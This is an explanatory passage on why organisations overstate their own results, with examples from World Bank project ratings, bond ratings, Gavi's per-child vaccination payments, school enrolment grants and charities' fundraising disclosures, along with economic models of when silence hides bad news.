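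Here researchers can compare two ratings of the same project, which they could not do for GTZ. Michaelowa and Borrmann found that each year from 1994 to 2002, between 16% and 41% of projects received a lower rating in the fuller assessment than in the earlier one. The difference in overall success rates was usually smaller. In 1994, 81% of these projects were rated successful in the earlier ratings and 70% in the assessments, but in 2000 the assessments were slightly more favourable.

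Kilby and Michaelowa later studied 1,371 projects with both ratings. The assessments changed 157 from satisfactory to unsatisfactory and 45 in the other direction. This gap is not clear evidence of flattery, because about 79% of the projects had started with a satisfactory rating, so many more could fall than rise. The assessments lowered 14.6% of the satisfactory ratings and raised almost the same share of the unsatisfactory ones, 15.4%.

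Together, these changes lowered the share of satisfactory projects by about 8 percentage points. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the evaluation group was more likely to choose projects with good first ratings. Some projects may also have got worse between the two ratings. But since 1995 the first rating in the database has already been through the desk check, so the staff's original ratings may have been more generous than the comparison suggests. The figures are consistent with a modest upward bias in the Bank's ratings of itself, much smaller than the 20-point gap at GTZ.

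Kilby and Michaelowa also asked whether politics affected the evaluators. If a country held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council at the time of the assessment, its projects were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to be rated satisfactory than their first ratings would suggest. Among the countries that owed the Bank most, the difference was 13 to 15 points. These estimates leave out the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the pattern was reversed. Kilby and Michaelowa found no consistent effect for American aid, votes at the United Nations or a seat on the Bank's own board. Because they tried several political measures and only one mattered, the result would be more convincing if other researchers found it in new data.

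A seat on the Bank's board did affect the timing of assessments. Those that changed a rating took about a year longer than the others to appear. Downgrades were delayed even longer for countries with a seat on the board, while upgrades for those countries came out faster. The evaluators' comfort may matter too, since they were more likely to assess projects in countries that attract many tourists, even after Kilby and Michaelowa accounted for population and income. This affected which projects they visited but does not show that they rated those projects generously.

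Other reviews found that Bank staff were too optimistic. In 2008 the evaluation group judged 80% of projects at least moderately satisfactory, which met the Bank's target. But *World Bank monitoring weak* (Bretton Woods Project, 2008) reports that the group also found significant differences between the Bank's ratings and its own, and warned that over-optimism could delay help for failing projects. Over-optimism also affected judgements made before any money was spent. *World Bank’s risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (Bretton Woods Project, 2016) reports that staff who prepared loans for policy reforms identified environmental and social risks just over half as often as the group's experts did.

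The World Bank tracks how often its staff's ratings differ from those of its Independent Evaluation Group, and calls the difference the "disconnect". The group's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), which drew on interviews with 110 managers and staff, concluded that pressure over this number was one reason staff treated their reports as a requirement to satisfy and wrote them less candidly. A small disconnect may therefore mean that staff have become more honest, or that they have learned which rating the evaluators are likely to accept. The group's *Self-Evaluation and Learning* urged managers to pay less attention to the disconnect.

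A downgrade does not prove dishonesty. Inadequate evidence was a factor in 70% of the downgrades described in *Behind the Mirror*. In those cases, the evaluators may have concluded only that the staff had not shown that the project succeeded. The Bank would need better monitoring to tell an exaggerated result from a real one that nobody had measured properly.

Even a rating that everybody agrees on can flatter a project, because the Bank judges each project against that project's own objectives. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) warns that projects with modest aims may get good ratings without evidence that people's lives improved. If a school project's objective is to build more classrooms, it can succeed by building them, whether or not the pupils learn more. Average ratings rose from 3.8 out of 6 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020 and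 then levelled off, but they don't show how much of the rise came from better projects and how much from easier objectives.

### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit ratings are a commercial example of the auditee paying. Investors use them to judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, but the company usually pays for the rating. Until the 1970s, investors paid. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied the change at Standard & Poor's, which began charging companies in 1974, a few years after its competitor Moody's. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

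The rise was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where a rating agency had most to gain from being generous. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the German figures. However, it relies on a single change at one agency. In an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned the new payment rules at random.

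## Why might an organisation prefer not to know or not to tell?

If an organisation never measures its results, it doesn't need a lenient evaluator or false figures to hide bad ones. Lant Pritchett, an economist who had spent about a dozen years at the World Bank, tried to explain in *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) why governments and aid agencies so rarely tested their programmes rigorously. He argued that people who promote a programme can often raise more money for it if nobody finds out how well it works.

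### Raising money without a test

Pritchett uses the term "advocate" for someone who wants the largest possible budget for a programme. The advocate can seek money from three groups. Core supporters need little proof, because they care deeply about the cause or have a contract to supply the programme. A middle group, roughly the general public, will pay if they believe the programme works well enough to be worth their own money. Hard-headed economists accept only a randomised trial as evidence. The advocate can pay for a trial, or try the programme in a few places and spend the money on publicity instead.

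Suppose the clinic charity wants to expand. Some of the children it vaccinates would have got their vaccines elsewhere, but nobody knows how many. Everyone, including the charity, thinks each $1,000 is equally likely to add 4 or 20 vaccinated children, an average of 12. The middle group gives $800,000 as long as it expects at least 10 per $1,000. The economists control another $500,000 and want a trial that shows at least 15.

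| | No trial | Trial finds 20 | Trial finds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Middle group | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Economists | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $200,000 |

If the charity runs a trial, it can expect $850,000 on average, before paying for the trial. That is less than it can expect without one. Even a free trial would be worth running only if the charity were more than 62% sure of a good result.

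Nobody in the example has said anything false, and the public's belief is as accurate as the charity's. The charity would be misleading the public only if it privately suspected that the true figure was 4.

If the middle group had a higher threshold of 15 children per $1,000, publicity alone would raise only $200,000, and the charity would do better to risk a trial. The model therefore predicts that advocates will avoid tests when people already believe in their programme and seek them when people doubt it. An advocate who is confident of an outstanding result also has reason to run a test.

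An advocate who publicised a rival's bad trial results would invite the same treatment. Pritchett expected advocates to tacitly agree to keep quiet about each other's failures and tell the public that aid works and the world needs more of it.

The Affordable Medicines Facility–malaria was a scheme to subsidise malaria medicines. The World Economic Forum's *2 key factors to consider in development programmes* (2015) describes how some people in Ghana were nervous about the country's application to join the first phase, and sometimes resisted it, because nobody had made clear who would take the blame for a bad result. One of them expressed a common view that the first phase should have tested how to continue the scheme, not whether to.

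*Do development organizations like to hear contrary findings* (Blattman 2013) describes an experiment by Brigham, Findley, Matthias, Petrey and Nielson, who invited microfinance institutions to consider having their lending evaluated. Some institutions received a summary of research that found microcredit effective, while others received a summary of very similar research, by the same authors, that found it ineffective. The favourable summary drew twice as many replies, and significantly more institutions agreed to consider an evaluation. The researchers took this as a sign of confirmation bias. The result also fits Pritchett's model, since an institution that has just read about a failure has more reason to fear one of its own. But some managers may have ignored the unfavourable invitation because it came from strangers who seemed to dislike their work.

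### Why agencies don't learn

Ruth Levine, who worked on aid evaluation at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, agreed with Pritchett in Boston Review that agency managers have reason to avoid the truth if their future funding depends on a high success rate. They are tempted to collect success stories instead. She added that an agency gains nothing by being the best at learning from its mistakes when other agencies behave the same way or worse.

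Levine's other two explanations apply even when nobody fears a bad result. If a girls' scholarship programme in Bangladesh does well in an evaluation, officials in India and Senegal can use the findings too. The agency that paid for the evaluation gets only part of the benefit, so it may decide it isn't worth the cost. Agencies also reward staff for starting projects and spending money, so staff don't want to delay a launch to collect baseline figures, and they often take money from the evaluation budget when the project itself needs more. Either problem could leave a successful programme untested, so a missing evaluation is weak evidence that anybody had something to hide.

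Agencies can also collect lessons without using them. Levine and William Savedoff wrote for the Center for Global Development that the World Bank was reasonably good at drawing lessons from its projects but mediocre at applying them. The Bank's board received many of these lessons in confidential documents.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In Pritchett's model, the middle group doesn't hold the missing trial against the charity. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a more suspicious audience would hold it against the charity. They considered someone who already has a result and can hide it but can't falsify it, because the audience can verify whatever is disclosed.

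In a simple example, three charities have each finished a trial. Funders would pay $100,000 for the best programme, $60,000 for the middle one and $20,000 for the worst. They know all three charities have results, but not how the programmes rank. If all three keep quiet, funders pay each the average, $60,000. The best charity therefore publishes and receives $100,000. The other two would then get $40,000 each if they stayed silent, so the middle charity publishes as well and receives $60,000. Funders now know that the silent charity is the worst, and it gets $20,000 whether it publishes or not.

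Economists call this unravelling, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) describes it as the standard prediction for situations like this. The reasoning holds for any number of quality levels, because the best of the silent charities always wants to separate itself from the rest. If unravelling always happened, funders would only have to check the results that charities published, because they could infer the unpublished ones.

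### When an organisation can stay silent safely

Unravelling stops if funders don't know whether a charity has a result to hide. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this exception to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose half of all charities have never run a trial and funders can't tell which ones. Tested charities with the best and middle results still publish. The silent charities now include three untested ones, worth $60,000 on average, for every one hiding a bad result, so funders pay each silent charity $50,000. A charity hiding a bad result gains $30,000 by keeping quiet, and each untested charity loses $10,000 because it can't prove that it has nothing to hide. If only one charity in ten were untested, a silent charity would get $30,000.

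An organisation can hide part of a result when readers don't know how much evidence it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment fund whose clients don't know how long it has been trading. Its manager can leave out some early losses and present a shorter record. Readers of an AI developer's system card may likewise not know whether a test missing from the card was ever run.

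Publishing can also be expensive, because a charity may have to pay for extra data collection or give useful information to its competitors. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) explains that a cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough. If publishing cost $10,000, the best and middle charities would still publish. At $50,000, the middle charity would have only $10,000 left, less than the $20,000 it would receive if it stayed silent and funders assumed the worst. It would therefore stay silent, and funders could no longer tell it from the failed charity.

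In theory, the middle charity could still prove itself by spending money where funders could see it. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that such spending can reveal the truth even if funders cannot verify anything else. In this example, the charity would have to spend $40,000 to earn its $60,000, because if it spent any less, the worst charity would gain by copying it. That would leave it with $20,000, the same as the worst charity, so it has no strong reason to do this.

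Funders often make yes-or-no decisions, which can prevent unravelling. Suppose a foundation renews a fixed grant for any programme it expects to be worth at least $50,000. If all three charities stay silent, it expects each programme to be worth $60,000 and renews every grant, so the best charity gains nothing by publishing. If the foundation instead assumed that a silent charity had failed, the best and middle charities would both publish. Either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on the foundation's expectations. Pritchett's middle group behaves like the trusting foundation, since it gives a fixed sum to any programme that meets its threshold.

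Disclosure theory also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high. Players tended to show high numbers and hide lower ones, which is the first step of unravelling. But the guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden, unless they had received repeated feedback. Professional funders have more experience than players in a laboratory, but they often lack that feedback because they may never learn what a silent charity was hiding.

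In a study outside the laboratory, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films that distributors withheld from critics before release earned more at American cinemas than similar films that critics had reviewed. Distributors may have had other reasons for withholding a film, but at least some filmgoers seem not to have guessed from the lack of reviews that it was poor.

Publishing every finding doesn't guarantee openness, because a charity may have chosen its questions to avoid unwelcome answers. *Covert learning and disclosure* studies people who choose in secret what to learn and then decide what to publish. Under some conditions they publish everything they learned, even where people who had been handed the information would have hidden some of it.

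### What the growth in trials shows

Duflo and Kremer (2003) reviewed randomised evaluations of education programmes and offered political explanations for why such evaluations were so rare. By 2015, researchers affiliated with J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, had run more than 1,000 of them in 90 countries, according to Persuasion's *Growth is all you need*. This growth needs explaining if programme advocates avoid trials.

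Many of the people behind the trials were academics rather than advocates, and a trial of one narrow programme with a clear answer gave them a good chance of publishing in a top journal. The sociologists de Souza Leão and Eyal trace the growth in trials to an alliance between groups in two fields who were fighting similar battles. Pritchett's paper may also have helped. A post by the Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker, counts it among the works that led to a movement for more evaluation through collective action.

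Pritchett gave another explanation in a conversation reported on Oxfam's blog. He called randomisation "a weapon of the weak", a sign that the political case for aid had become vulnerable since the end of the Cold War. He said Henry Kissinger wouldn't have demanded a trial before approving aid to a country. This explanation fits Pritchett's model, because advocates have less to lose from a test if voters no longer assume that aid works.

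The number of trials is also a poor guide to how many programmes remain untested. In *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2018), the economist Martin Ravallion warned that the popularity of trials could distort the evidence available to policymakers. Researchers can randomly assign villages to a programme, but they can't randomise a national trade policy.

Pritchett's main reply was that few decisions depend on trials. In *An Homage to the Randomistas* (Center for Global Development, 2014), written for J-PAL's tenth anniversary, he called the rise of rigorous methods astonishing but saw no evidence that the findings changed what governments did. Extreme poverty in Vietnam fell from over 40% to 16.9% between 2002 and 2008, and he credited none of this to randomised trials.

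Pritchett (2019), in *Randomizing Development*, argued that a programme needs political support and an organisation able to run it, as well as a sound design, and that a trial of the design does little for the other two. He cited a study of misaddressed letters from abroad. Every country had the same official rule about returning them, but the share returned ranged from none to all. He also recalled that Arvind Subramanian, in three years as a senior adviser in India, had never known trial results to play any role in discussions of the country's economic challenges. Pritchett chose these anecdotes to support his case, and some of them concern national economic policy, which trials were never likely to settle.

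Pritchett's two arguments are hard to apply to the same funder. A bad trial can cut a programme's budget only if the people who control the money pay attention to it, so advocates have little reason to fear trials that funders ignore. The arguments are easier to reconcile if they concern different funders. Pritchett accepts that trials can help charities and philanthropists, who give fairly small sums and want to know what their own money achieved. His 2002 model should therefore apply best to charities whose funders read evaluations, and least to ministries whose budgets never depended on evidence.

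People still disagree about whether trials matter. Ogden (2020) argued in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* that the researchers who run trials have gradually changed their work in response to critics such as Pritchett. In *More evidence won't save development*, Moss doubts that more trials would rebuild political support for aid after the dismantling of USAID, the American aid agency.

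### Registering a test in advance

Researchers can remove some of the doubt about hidden results by pre-registering a test. Before they start, they publish a plan in a public register that includes whom they will study and which measure will decide whether the programme worked. Funders can then see that a test took place, so Dye's exception no longer protects a charity that does not report the outcome. Anyone can also compare the final report with the plan to see if the charity switched to a more flattering measure.

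A register helps only if it is complete. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies an audience that cannot see how many extra experiments someone ran or the results of the unpublished ones. If a charity could run five unregistered trials and publish the best, funders would learn little about those five from the registration of a sixth.

Pre-registration also makes testing less attractive. In the example where half of all charities were untested, a charity that ran a trial in secret would receive $100,000, $60,000 or, if it hid a failure, $50,000. The average is $70,000, compared with $50,000 for a charity that runs no trial, so a secret trial is worth running if it costs less than $20,000. If funders count only registered trials, a charity whose trial fails receives $20,000, and the average falls to $60,000. If funders also believe that unregistered charities have no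 results to hide, they pay those charities $60,000 as well, so a charity gains nothing from a trial and still has to pay for it. The clinic charity, whose supporters already believed in it, would lose $150,000 on average by running one.

A cautious charity might run a small pilot in private and register a full trial only if the pilot went well. Funders who suspected this would pay charities without a registered trial less, which would put some pressure on those charities to register one.

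A foundation can apply much more pressure by making a registered trial a condition of full funding. If it paid untested programmes no more than $20,000, a trial would be worth up to $40,000 to the charity. But small charities that couldn't afford a trial would suffer, and others might turn to funders who asked for less proof. Levine's proposal would reduce both problems. She wanted governments, agencies, foundations and charities to agree on which major programmes to evaluate, share the cost of independent evaluations and commit in advance to using the results.

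## What happened when aid was paid according to reported results?

In 2000, the vaccine fund Gavi began paying $20 for each additional vaccinated child, under a programme called immunisation services support. It based the payments on the number of children a government reported as having received DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Health agencies often use DTP3 to judge a country's whole vaccination service. Interviewers for household surveys were also asking families about this vaccine, so researchers could later compare the survey results with the governments' reports.

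For the first two years, a country in the programme received money to invest in its services. From the third year, it earned rewards for vaccinating more children than it had at the start. Gavi paid the rewards only if a data quality audit showed that the country's figures were reliable. An audit of records can catch a district office that adds children to the clinics' totals, but it is much less likely to catch a nurse who records injections she never gave, because her register and monthly report will agree.

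Gavi explained in its *Immunisation services support ISS update* that its board had deliberately chosen to rely on governments' own figures because it needed recent data and wanted to strengthen national record systems instead of building separate ones. Gavi said it also knew from the start that these figures differed considerably from household surveys in some countries.

### Nearly twice as many children in the reports

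Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used household surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, and a statistical model to fill in the years without a survey. They then compared these estimates with governments' reports in the 51 countries that had received Gavi's payments.

| | Reported or paid | Estimate from surveys | Range of uncertainty |
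|---|---|---|---|
| Additional children with DTP3 | 13.9 million | 7.4 million | 5.7–9.2 million |
| Payments | $290 million | $150 million | $115–184 million |

Even the top of the range for payments is $106 million below what Gavi paid. If the survey estimate is right, each additional child cost Gavi about $39 instead of $20. The 13.9 million reported children at $20 each come to $278 million, so the $290 million seems to include some money that was not a reward for those children.

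The University of Washington press release *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) gives the results by country. Of the 51 countries, six reported about four times as many additional immunized children as the surveys implied, ten reported more than double, and 23 exaggerated by less than that. Eight reported too few, and the counts leave out the other four. In total, 39 countries over-reported, or about three in four, although the release also says "two out of three". In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official reports but closer to 50% in the surveys.

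The evidence so far does not show that the payments caused the exaggeration. To test this, Lim and colleagues examined how the gap between official and survey coverage changed in each country when it joined the programme. Comparing a country with itself removes any error that stays constant there, and they also allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. They found that the payments significantly widened the gap. But the gaps were also large during the Universal Childhood Immunisation campaign, an earlier effort built around targets, so governments may over-report even when they are not paid per child.

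### Honest reasons for a gap

Ruth Levine commented on the study in the Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008). She wrote that official figures had been higher than survey figures for many years, in both rich and poor countries. Some mothers forget a dose, which makes survey figures too low. Clinic records can be too high because health workers vaccinate the same child twice during a campaign, or find it easier to tick a box than to give an injection. Officials higher up may also inflate the totals. Levine assumed that the truth usually lies between the two figures, but the size of the gap surprised her.

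Surveys can also disagree with each other. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of Pakistani children born in the same year, one showing DTP3 coverage of 65% and the other 81%. A 2013–14 survey of the Democratic Republic of Congo found 60% coverage, but only 24% of the children had a vaccination card that showed the dose. Another 36% counted as vaccinated because of what their families remembered.

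Wrong population figures can also make honest records look fraudulent. *Global Routine Vaccination Coverage* notes that official coverage may be too high or too low if either the number of doses or the census is wrong. Suppose a district has 12,000 infants, but the census office thinks it has 10,000. Nurses vaccinate 9,000 and report this accurately, so official coverage is 90% when the true figure is 75%. If a household survey correctly finds 75% and a researcher multiplies that by the census figure, the result is 7,500 vaccinated children, and the nurses appear to have invented 1,500.

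These errors could easily explain a gap, but it is harder to see why they would suddenly grow when Gavi started paying. As a rough check, suppose the official figures were right in 1999 and families' forgetfulness explained the whole gap. Official coverage worldwide was then 81% and survey coverage was 69%, so surveys would have missed about 15% of vaccinated children. At that rate, surveys would have counted 11.8 million of the 13.9 million additional children. Lim and colleagues estimated 7.4 million, and the top of their range was 9.2 million. Even that higher figure would require surveys to have missed about a third of the additional children. That may have happened in some of the 51 countries, where records and memories could be worse than the world average.

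The payments can't explain all of the misreporting, because the eight countries that reported too few children gave up money by doing so. In the Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), one of Levine's colleagues suggested that both the official figures and the surveys might contain a great deal of error. He also complained that Lim and colleagues had used complicated methods to fill in missing years and had not published the equations. He proposed checking whether the gap between the two sets of figures was larger where the surveys were more accurate. A larger gap would mean that the official figures were probably at fault, while a smaller one would mean that the surveys probably were.

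### Gavi's own estimate

Gavi checked the payments itself and thought it might have overpaid eight countries by a total of $30 million to $40 million, a much lower figure. About $33 million of this was for a single country, which had so far received only half of it. Three other countries would have earned slightly more if Gavi had used better figures. Gavi raised no concern about 35 of the 51 countries, because their reports were close to the other estimates or because they had received no rewards. It was still examining four more.

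Gavi also objected that Lim and colleagues had counted two countries that never received a reward and had combined investment money with the rewards. Including the investment money would help explain why $290 million works out to more than $20 per reported child.

But Gavi's comparison was not fully independent, because it tested governments' reports against estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, that draw partly on governments' reports. Lim and colleagues had found that coverage measured by surveys rose more slowly than these estimates too. Gavi also had its own donors to satisfy, so it was not neutral. The true overpayment could be anywhere between the two estimates of it, or possibly outside that range.

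### A comparison with measles

Gavi paid for DTP3 but not for measles vaccinations, although the same nurses gave both and the same surveys covered both. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2014) compared the two vaccines to test whether the payments affected the gap between reported and surveyed coverage. If forgetful families or poor census figures caused the gap, it should have grown about equally for both vaccines. Their sample had 91 surveys from 41 African countries, some from before 2000 and some after.

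They estimated an equation that, in simpler notation, is

ΔW = β₀ + β₁ΔD + β₂P + β₃V + β₄(P × V) + ε

ΔW is the change in official coverage and ΔD is the change in survey coverage. P is 1 from 2000 onwards and 0 before. V is 1 for DTP3 and 0 for measles, and ε is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, β₄, measures how much faster official DTP3 coverage grew after 2000 than would be expected from the surveys, the measles figures and the earlier trend.

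In their slides on the study, Sandefur and Glassman reported that official DTP3 coverage was 13% higher after 2000. Some of that rise was real, but it was 4.6% more than the surveys showed. Measles figures also became more inflated, though by less, and the difference between the two vaccines was 2.3%. Measured by yearly changes instead of levels, the extra growth for DTP3 was 4.5% a year. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, they concluded that the payments had led countries to overestimate DTP3 coverage by about 5%.

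The slides give no standard errors for the vaccination estimates, so they don't show how easily chance could have produced a difference of 2.3%. The design is still more persuasive than a simple comparison of reports and surveys, because most honest errors should affect both vaccines. But anything else that distorted only the DTP3 figures around 2000 would produce the same pattern.

Dolan and MacNeil (2017) later found that official figures exceeded survey estimates by about as much for DTP3 as for four other vaccination measures. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* matched 71 national surveys with official figures for children from 2009 to 2013. Official DTP3 coverage was typically 27 percentage points above survey coverage, and the gaps for the other measures were between 26 and 30 points. In countries eligible for Gavi's money,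 the gaps were larger than elsewhere for every vaccine, but the DTP3 gap was still almost the same as the others.

The gaps are so large partly because Dolan and MacNeil counted only doses recorded on a card. In the Congolese survey, that rule would have reduced coverage from 60% to 24%. Their study also covered a period after most of the years Lim and colleagues had examined, and it compared levels, so it could not show whether DTP3 figures jumped when the payments began. A nurse who recorded a DTP3 dose she had not given may also have filled in the rest of the child's record. That would have inflated the figures for other vaccines too, and the comparison with measles would then understate the effect of the payments.

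The studies make it likely that Gavi's payments increased over-reporting, but other causes probably account for most of the gap between official and survey coverage. The studies also don't show who was responsible. Sandefur and Glassman describe this as a case of governments misleading donors, but the same totals could come from nurses who exaggerated to please their supervisors, a possibility Lim raised. Finding out would require tracing children from the registers to their homes and following the figures from each clinic to the capital. Gavi said it had found no misuse of its money, but countries could have earned the money with false figures and still spent all of it on vaccination services.

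Gavi's support could still have raised vaccination rates despite the over-reporting. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* looked for gains from that support using only household surveys, which governments could not inflate. The share of children vaccinated against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose by about 8 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 14. Measles coverage rose by 11 points, although the $20 payments did not apply to measles vaccination.

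### When schools misled the government

In their second case, Sandefur and Glassman describe governments that believed false figures. Several African countries abolished primary school fees and began to give schools a grant for each pupil they reported. Because this money came from the central government instead of parents, every school now had a reason to overstate its enrollment to the ministry.

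Sandefur and Glassman compared changes in official enrolment, which came from school reports, with changes in enrolment measured by household surveys. They made 21 comparisons from 14 African countries. The table shows five of them, in percentage points. All five countries had abolished fees by the end of the period.

| Country and period | Change in school reports | Change in surveys | Difference |
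|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 | 21.4 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | +16.9 | +1.9 | 15.0 |
| Ethiopia, 2000–2005 | +21.6 | +12.0 | 9.6 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | +36.9 | +38.1 | −1.2 |
| Lesotho, 2004–2009 | −2.0 | +7.9 | −9.9 |

Across all 21 comparisons, official enrolment rose by 12.9 points on average and survey enrolment by 9.8. Outside Africa, official figures rose slightly less than survey figures. Tanzania is an important exception, because enrolment rose sharply after the country abolished fees, and the surveys confirmed the increase. Grants per pupil give schools a reason to exaggerate enrolment, but not every school system responds in the same way.

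After adjusting for the change in enrolment measured by surveys, Sandefur and Glassman found that official enrolment grew about 10 points more where school fees had been abolished. The estimate is based on only 21 comparisons, and its standard error of 3.6 means the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. When they used enrolment levels from 46 surveys instead of changes, the estimate fell to 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.8, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

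Two separate surveys in Kenya showed no rise in enrolment when the country abolished school fees in 2003, according to the Center for Global Development. *Can free provision reduce demand for public services?* (2014) found that enrolment in the free schools stagnated after 2003, while private schools that charged fees grew rapidly. Another honest explanation for part of the gap, then, is that free schools may have forgotten to remove pupils from their registers when they left for private ones. The free schools would still have received a grant for each of these pupils, so they had little reason to correct their registers.

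The ministry may have been partly to blame, since rising enrolment made its policy look successful. But it was paying for pupils who weren't there, and it needed accurate numbers to decide where to send teachers and books. A donor can protect itself by commissioning a household survey every few years, but a ministry that must fund thousands of schools needs a figure for each one, which a national survey of a few thousand families can't provide. Sandefur and Glassman proposed larger surveys linked to visits to schools and clinics, so that governments could check their own records.

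### What Gavi changed

After Lim and colleagues published their study, Gavi suspended the payments and asked a team of outside experts for advice. In March 2009, it resumed payments to all but seven countries. Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS* reports that the experts wanted it to calculate rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates, which combine several sources. They also wanted part of the reward to depend on the proportion of children vaccinated. A country with a growing population can vaccinate more children every year while that proportion falls.

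Levine had suggested that Gavi consider penalties for governments that persistently gamed the figures. As the condition for overstating shows, a government that faces no penalty risks little more than losing money it should never have received.

Gavi had ended the programme by 2014, but it still tied some grants for health systems to vaccination results. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Victoria Fan and Kate McQueston, 2014) describes the new rules for these grants. Each country needed an independent way to assess its official data and had to run two household surveys every five years. If the estimates differed by more than 5%, the country had to explain why and plan improvements.

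A 5% limit is strict when two surveys of the same Pakistani children can differ by 16 percentage points. Many honest governments would have had to explain a gap caused by the survey. An explanation is easy to give, but a large fine would often have punished them for sampling error.

Other funders that pay for health results must also decide how much to check. Fan and McQueston cite experience from the World Bank's fund for results-based health programmes suggesting that independent verification was not too expensive, but they give no figures. Most donors still verified results separately, and few supported a joint scheme that could have let them share the expense.

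Exaggerated figures are also easier to detect than to prevent. McQueston and Fan questioned whether the new rules would make official data more accurate or only expose over-reporting. The same question had already come up with Gavi's audits in 2002 and 2003. Experiments that changed how inspectors were chosen and paid offer better evidence on prevention, though none of them involved vaccination.

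### More optimistic official figures

Official vaccination figures did not become more accurate after Gavi stopped paying $20 a child. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* examined how WHO and UNICEF corrected governments' estimates between 1999 and 2017. For poorer countries, the average size of a correction, whether up or down, stayed at roughly 6 percentage points. Upward and downward corrections nearly cancelled out in 1999, but by 2017 WHO and UNICEF were lowering low-income countries' figures by an average of 6 points and lower-middle-income countries' figures by an average of 3.

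By the end of the period, more than a quarter of the estimates from low-income countries were cut by at least 10 points, while only 1% were raised by that much. The trend also appeared among vaccines that countries had used since the 1990s, so it was not explained by new vaccines, which are harder to count at first.

The Center's researchers didn't know what caused the increase. The $20 payments can't explain an increase that continued after they ended, although Gavi's later grants also rewarded good results. The researchers wondered whether data got worse as countries became too rich for some kinds of aid, but the largest increase in optimism was in the poorest countries, which still depended on aid. WHO and UNICEF may also have become stricter, in which case governments could have been exaggerating just as much in 1999 without anyone correcting them.

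## Do charities and programme developers report better results than independent evaluators find?

Household surveys gave researchers a second count of vaccinated children, but few charities have their results counted by anyone else. Their spending is easier to check than their results. In the United States, most charities with more than a small income must send the Internal Revenue Service a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone can ask to see. They report on it how much they spend on programmes, administration and fundraising.

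Donors and the watchdog groups that rate charities use the form to calculate the programme ratio, the share of spending that goes to programmes. Charities with better ratios tend to receive more donations and pay their managers more, so managers gain by understating fundraising costs. The accounting researcher Michelle Yetman told Byrne (2024), in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*, that the tax authority doesn't audit these forms because charities owe no tax on them. The risk is therefore small, and q is close to zero in the condition for overstating.

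### Charities that report no fundraising costs

Many charities say they spend nothing on fundraising. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* describes a study of charities that received at least $50,000 in private gifts in 2000. Of these, 37% reported no fundraising costs, and so did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more. A Scripps Howard News Service count, described in Nonprofit Quarterly, found that 15,389 organisations with budgets of at least $1 million, 41% of all organisations that size, reported no such costs.

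Some charities that report zero fundraising costs may be reporting accurately. A clinic funded by patients' fees doesn't need to ask for donations, and a hospital may have a separate foundation that raises money for it. In *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) tried to find out how many zeros were false by searching charities' websites for signs of fundraising and, where they could, comparing the forms with audited accounts. The accounts often listed fundraising costs that the same charity had left off its form. The researchers concluded that false reporting explained at least some of the zeros.

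In *Misreporting Fundraising*, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006) studied organisations that had hired firms to telephone donors, and so had certainly spent money on fundraising. In New York, these firms kept 73 cents of every dollar they raised by telephone between 1994 and 2001. Several states made the firms report what they collected and what they kept, so the researchers could match each campaign to the organisation's own Form 990.

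One example shows how much the accounting matters. A charity collects $100,000 and spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. A telephone fundraising firm then raises another $25,000, keeps $18,750 as its fee and passes on $6,250, which the charity spends on programmes.

| What the charity reports | Programme ratio | Fundraising costs as a share of donations |
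|---|---|---|
| The whole fee as a fundraising cost | 58% | 31% |
| Half the fee as programme spending | 66% | 24% |
| Only the $6,250 it received | 69% | 19% |

The practice in the first row follows the rules, and the one in the third breaks them. The practice in the second row can be legitimate if the calls also did some of the charity's work, such as teaching people about a disease, but only 23% of the sample said they used the accounting standard that allows this.

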